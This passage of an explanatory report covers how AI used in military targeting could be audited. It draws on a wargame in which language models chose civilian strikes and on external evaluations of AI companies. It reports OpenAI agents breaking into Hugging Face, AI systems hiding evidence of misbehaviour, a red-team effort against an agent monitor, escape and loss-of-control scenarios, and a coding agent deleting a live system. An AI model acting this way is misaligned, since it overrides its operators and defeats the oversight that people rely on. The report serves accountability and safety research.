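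His account shows that review could be fast, but not that it was careless. If a program is right 95 times in 100, a perfectly careful reviewer will accept 95 of every 100 proposals. Judging a reviewer's care requires knowing what share of the false positives they catch, which Wolf calls the "detection rate". Suppose two officers each review 100 proposals, of which ten are wrong. One accepts them all, while the other rejects nine of the wrong ones and accepts the rest. Their acceptance rates are fairly similar, at 100 and 91 per cent, but their detection rates are zero and 90 per cent.

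The reported check on Lavender's targets allows a rough estimate of how many errors staff could catch. Staff confirmed only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, so they could catch a wrongly marked woman but not a wrongly marked man. If 3,700 people were on the list by mistake and one in ten of them was a woman, a flawless check would remove 370 and leave 3,330. Spending more care or time on the same check could not raise the detection rate above 10 per cent.

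The officers said they had to treat the program's answer almost as an order, so their behaviour was also not simply automation bias. Someone who follows that instruction may not particularly trust the program. RUSI suggests that hurried reviews probably came from a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tiredness. A log showing a 20-second review would be consistent with all of these causes, and with obedience. The instruction itself would be better evidence of the cause, as would a comparison with how long the same officers took on quiet days.

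If staff really approved nearly everything, investigators could learn more about Lavender from the strikes on junior targets than they could learn about a model from most strikes, because people would have changed little of its output. They could compare the names of the men killed with independent evidence of who they were. But they would first need a list of those strikes, and nobody has published one.

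### Testing language models in a simulated war

Unlike investigators working from open-source evidence, researchers who test a model themselves know which version they ran, what information it received and which options it passed over. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used this approach to compare how three language models chose targets in a simulated conflict.

Each simulation had six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Another prompt summarised the results and started the next turn. Drinkall ran each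 model 30 times, with the conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, for 90 simulations in total.

| | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 17 per cent | About a third | 67 per cent |
| Average civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |

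All three models attacked civilian targets. Only the gap between Gemini and LLaMA in the number of civilian strikes was statistically reliable, and the differences in dual-use strikes could have been chance. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The strikes the models chose averaged 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five.

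Because the test records every action, civilian strikes can be reported as a share of actions as well as a share of simulations. Six countries take three actions in each of 14 turns, which makes 252 actions per simulation. LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation are about 1.4 per cent of its actions, and Gemini's 0.90 are about 0.4 per cent. The same behaviour can be described as occurring in "two-thirds of simulations" or in "one action in 70". Neither figure shows whether the models were worse than human officers, because Drinkall had no human players for comparison.

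The test is good evidence that models given the same task can differ substantially, so it matters which one a military uses. It is much weaker evidence of how military systems behave in the field, which Drinkall doesn't claim to predict. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to choose violence. The expected deaths for each kind of target are averages of only three past events, so they are useful for ranking the models but not for estimating real harm.

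The bigger difference is in the kind of mistake. Drinkall's simulation always labelled hospitals as hospitals, so it tested whether a model would choose to attack one. At Minab, the school reportedly had a military label. A model that never attacked anything labelled as a hospital or school could do perfectly in Drinkall's test and still have recommended striking the school at Minab.

A fielded model is also only one part of a larger system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites Manson's reporting that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. A language model in such a system might only summarise or rank what other programs had found, a much narrower task than running a country's war.

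Drinkall argues that some of the tendencies might survive in military versions, because ingrained associations are hard to train out of a model. The closest match is Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 for military planning. It would be reasonable to test Defense Llama for the same behaviour, but not to assume the result, since the adaptation could have made it more cautious or more willing to strike.

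The simulations also show why rerunning a model once after a bad decision may not be enough. Gemini attacked a civilian target in about one simulation in six. Anyone who repeated one of those simulations once would probably have seen no civilian strike, and might have concluded that the original record was wrong. A scoring program like Lavender would probably give the same answer every time it received the same data. With a language model, an investigator who somehow obtained the exact prompt and version behind a strike would need to run it dozens of times to learn how often it made that recommendation.

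## What can these methods add to external audits of AI systems?

Rerunning a model dozens of times requires access that conflict investigators almost never get. AI companies give this access to some external auditors, who examine a system with the company's cooperation but do not build or operate it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. The tests of GPT-5 covered deception, cyberattacks and the planning of biology experiments, among other risks.

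METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, is one of the main auditors. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The access included the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

| | What an auditor can get | What a conflict investigator has instead |
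|---|---|---|
| Model | The model itself, to run many times | Strikes that may have involved it, or a public model of the same family |
| Documents | Test results, training records and safety documents | Contracts, court filings and leaks |
| Logs | Transcripts of what the model received and produced | An officer's memory of a screen |
| Interviews | Staff whom the company makes available | Staff who talk without permission, usually anonymously |

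The conflict investigator is worse off in the first three rows, but not necessarily in the last, because an employee in an arranged interview knows that her employer may find out what she says. The officers who described 20-second checks on Lavender's targets would probably have been more guarded with a military spokesperson in the room.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw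 reasoning and arranged conversations with staff.

With the transcripts, they could answer questions that no one studying Minab can. They established how many agents took part, which models the agents ran on and what reasons appeared in their written reasoning. They also estimated that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it, but the transcripts are far better evidence for level 7, the model's behaviour, than any public source has provided about a strike.

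The investigators' access was limited. Nearly all the data came from a single week, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of the company's systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the quality of its own inquiry. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could read what it had done but could not run it to test how often it would do the same again.

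Shortly after the break-in, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically. According to The Decoder, it also wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. An armed force could adopt the same practices for strikes that kill civilians.

### What may an evaluator publish?

Reporters who obtain a leak decide for themselves what to print, within the law, while an auditor on a company's premises has signed an agreement that can restrict what they publish. On 13 October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing for their trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish.

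Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. InternetUA, which quotes the announcement at length, reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, including METR. Two of the others have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

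| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and monitoring records | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
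| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Its view of whether the redactions were justified | How redactions and refused attestations affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

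Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them.

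Anthropic's terms look better for readers, but readers may not always get much evidence. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. To avoid helping competitors, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would trust a newspaper's account of an anonymous source, but they at least know how much is missing.

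### Would this access reach a war?

Evaluators embedded in an AI company probably could not observe how a military uses its models, at least under the terms described here. They can see only what the company can see, and Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not see how Claude was used once the Pentagon had deployed it. A METR researcher with an Anthropic laptop would therefore find no prompts from the war on Iran. OpenAI says that its initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which also excludes use by a customer's targeting staff.

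Someone studying the prompts and answers would need separate permission from the military, a security clearance and access to its networks. The findings might be classified too.

An embedded evaluator could still examine how the company prepared the model for military customers. She could ask whether anyone had tested its ability to rank targets, what the company had told Palantir about its weaknesses, and whether staff had raised concerns. She could also run her own test, such as giving the model an invented file in which an old record lists a building as an arms depot and a recent satellite image shows a playground there. If in 40 of 50 trials the model recommended the building as a target without mentioning the discrepancy, the military would have a good reason not to rely on it to spot stale data.

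METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A test like this can find a weakness before anyone is hurt, whereas conflict investigators usually start only after an attack.

### Harm missing from the operator's records

Auditors depend on the operator's records and may not notice what is missing from them. In seven weeks of American strikes on Yemen in 2025, Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. The Pentagon later accepted civilian deaths in three incidents, all of which Airwars had referred to it. If an auditor had counted only the deaths the military accepted when measuring the harm from targeting software, they would have had three incidents to study, and perhaps fewer without the referrals.

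The Pentagon's death counts were lower than Airwars's for some attacks and higher for others. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths from the attack on the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars had counted at least 84. But it accepted five deaths from a strike on a house in Sanaa, where Airwars had found three or four. The military's reviewers may have had information that outsiders lacked, which is a good reason to compare both sets of records.

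Lists of strikes compiled by outsiders can also help an auditor test whether a military's log is complete. Suppose the log omits one strike in ten. An auditor who samples only from the log will never find a missing strike, however large the sample. If she instead looks in the log for 30 strikes from an outside list, she has about a 96 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.9³⁰).

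This calculation assumes that the documented strikes are as likely to be missing as any others. They may not be, since most of them harmed civilians and some drew official attention. The check would still be worth doing, because the American military once said it had no record of any strike in the district where its bomb had killed Masih Mubarez's family.

### Habits worth borrowing

Conflict investigators have had to learn to make a case when the other side controls most of the evidence. Auditors have more evidence, but the company they are auditing still chooses much of it, so several of the same practices would help.

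One practice that auditors can borrow is specifying how much a finding claims. The four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI are quite specific: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Each needs different evidence. Even if tests fail to provoke subversion, models may have attempted it in internal use, just as a program's presence at a headquarters doesn't show that staff used it in a particular strike. A press release stating that "independent experts found the model safe" would hide these differences.

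Grading what employees tell evaluators would be better than leaving out unconfirmed claims. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo must omit a claim from a staff conversation if the company won't attest to it and Apollo can't establish it independently. This gives the company a say in which of its employees' statements become public. OpenAI has some reason for caution, because an engineer may be wrong or may be guessing about another team's work. But Airwars publishes claims from a single source and grades them "weak". An evaluator could similarly publish that one engineer described a problem and nobody confirmed it.

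Preserving evidence has become harder because the system under investigation may interfere with it. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record the systems' activity as critical security infrastructure. The Berkeley Protocol's hashes and custody logs would help, provided the AI systems cannot write to where the company stores them.

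Auditors also need to check whether two reports are independent. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face incident drew partly on METR's investigation, which used data that OpenAI had supplied. If the supplied transcripts were incomplete, both reports could contain the same error. METR also read the transcripts with help from OpenAI's models, including one that had taken part in the incident. Hugging Face's server records would be a more independent check on what happened on its own systems.

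Publishing the method lets others look for mistakes even when they can't see the data. An evaluator can usually describe, without revealing trade secrets, how she chose transcripts, what she searched for and how many she read herself.

An operator should have a right of reply. When Microsoft disputed parts of the reporting on its leaked files, readers could weigh its answer against the documents. Redactions, however, take evidence away from readers. Evaluators will have to accept some redactions because companies have legitimate secrets, but they can hold one round for correcting facts, with the replies published, and a separate round for removing specified secrets.

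### Watching for AI outside human control

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) tried to apply open-source methods directly to an AI safety problem. They asked whether outsiders could detect loss of control, meaning an AI system operating outside human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists, whose names are confidential, including human rights investigators and people who track nuclear proliferation.

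The study considers two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes from the system it was running on and acquires computing power or money for itself. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. The study argues that the second deserves attention sooner because it requires no new capability. It also warns that as agents prove useful, people check their work less and hand over authority they never meant to give. The American targeter who kept clicking "accept" in Maven may be a mild case of this.

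Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that a monitor could look for, and rate each by how feasible it is to observe and how much it would reveal. Only two score high on both. One is transcripts, posted by users, in which an AI system deceives or disobeys them. An existing observatory has collected hundreds of these. The other is output that goes far beyond the task or is far too sophisticated for it. Procurement records, budgets and incident databases are easy to obtain but less revealing, which is also true for military AI.

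A collection of posted transcripts can show that a behaviour occurs but not how often, because people post the strange conversations and not the ordinary ones. Counts of wrongful strikes have the same weakness. Some transcripts will also be fake, or will come from users who asked the model to play a role.

The study finds infrastructure more promising. It says the most reliable place to look is traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that depends on such a model must keep contacting it. It argues that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access. But it also notes that the cloud companies are the ones who can see the traffic, and it rates the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections or copies as low without a regulator's help. Public internet records could reveal a new server, but probably not what an agent was doing on it.

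The authors acknowledge most of these limits. They describe open-source methods as a complement to inside access that cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Outsiders will see less as more agents run on their owners' machines. Nobody had confirmed a case of loss of control when the paper appeared on 23 June 2026, so the authors could not test their methods on one. OpenAI later disclosed that activity related to the July incident had begun in training in May. An outside monitor would have had little chance of noticing that activity inside the company's training systems.

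The study's strongest argument is that companies mostly test models before release, but some failures appear only when a model is used with old software by hurried staff. In December 2025, for example, Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A test of the agent by itself could easily have missed this problem. A test of Maven's software on labelled images could likewise miss what happens when the software receives a record that nobody has updated for a decade.

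### What should a strike record contain?

If the military kept a short record of AI's role in a strike, auditors could examine that role much as METR examined OpenAI's agents. The record would need at least six entries. The example below uses the invented strike on the repair garage.

| Entry | Example | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The building-proposal program, version 4.2 | Whether staff used AI, and which model to test |
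| Inputs | Last week's images, the owner's score and a two-year-old entry calling the garage a depot | Whether the data was stale |
| Output | "Rocket store", score 62, with the threshold at 60 | Whether the model was wrong or the threshold was low |
| Reviewer | An officer's code number and the pages she opened | Whom to interview, and whether she saw the customers' bills |
| Time taken | 40 seconds | Whether she could have read the file |
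| Decision | Approved, with a one-line reason | Whether she had grounds besides the program's output |

Staff should also write "none" in the first entry when they used no AI. Otherwise a blank could mean either that they used none or that nobody filled in the form, and a command could again say that it had "no way of knowing". Staff also need to keep records of rejected proposals, because nobody can calculate the program's error rate from approved targets alone.

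If several programs contributed, the record should list each one. In the garage case, an auditor who saw only the final proposal might miss the mistranslated message behind it.

This record would usually establish whether the program was used in a particular strike (level 5) and would give auditors most of what they need for level 7. It would not settle level 6, because it wouldn't show what the officer would have done without the program. To estimate that, the military could have second officers review a random sample of files with the program's recommendations removed. If they rejected many more targets than the first officers did, the recommendations were probably changing decisions. This would show an average effect, not what happened at the garage.

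Some existing rules come close to requiring such a record. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a principle that its AI be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. That principle mainly concerns how developers build a system and how well staff understand it, so a program could arguably meet the principle without keeping a log for each strike. The military could also copy the NGA's existing label for AI-generated intelligence into the strike file.

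Congress could also use the annual civilian casualty report it already requires from the Pentagon. The report lists individual incidents, so the Pentagon could state whether AI contributed to the choice of target in each one. An answer of "unknown" would also be informative, especially if it appeared often.

### Secrecy, speed and the enemy

The record does not have to be public. An armed force could object that publishing it would expose sources, since the inputs might include an intercepted call and the caller would learn that someone was listening. But strike files are already classified, and a cleared inspector or a congressional committee could read the new entries in the same way. OpenAI has agreed to something similar, since Transluce's complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board even if the public version is redacted. Readers would still have to trust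 the inspector, as METR's readers have to trust METR.

The military could make later tampering detectable without revealing what the records contain. At the end of each day, it would combine that day's records and a long random number in one file, compute a hash of the file and publish the hash. An inspector who read the file a year later could compute the hash again to check that nobody had changed a record since that day. She would need other evidence, including the outside lists of strikes, to check that the records were accurate and complete to begin with.

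Speed is a more serious objection, because a crew defending its own troops may have only seconds. But software can automatically record the version, inputs, output and times, so the reviewer would only have to add a reason. At 15 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 targets would take about four hours in total, shared among the reviewers. In an emergency, the crew could add the reason afterwards.

The objection also raises doubts about human review. If an officer planning a strike days ahead can't spare 15 seconds to give a reason, she may not have read the file carefully. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions, partly because the software leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

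Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. At a gigabyte per strike, records of the 13,500 American strikes on Iran would fill 13.5 terabytes, a tiny fraction of what the Israeli military reportedly kept on Microsoft's Dutch servers. Including rejected proposals could multiply the total several times, but it would still not be large by military standards. Raw drone video would take much more space, so staff might have to save only the clips that the program used.

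The enemy could exploit some of the details. If a militia learned that the program looked for trucks arriving at night, it would move its trucks by day, and it might park some beside an opponent's house in the hope that the air force would bomb it. This is a good reason to keep the features and thresholds secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold overall figures, such as the share of strikes that used AI, the typical length of a review and the share of proposals that staff rejected. The military could publish these after six months, by which time it would probably have changed the software.

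A central archive would also be a tempting target for spies, and a leak could identify the officers as well as the methods. The military could reduce the damage, but not remove the risk, by storing the officers' names separately and keeping each command's records on its own network. But much of this information already passes through the targeting platform, so an enemy with access to that platform would learn a good deal even if the military kept no archive.
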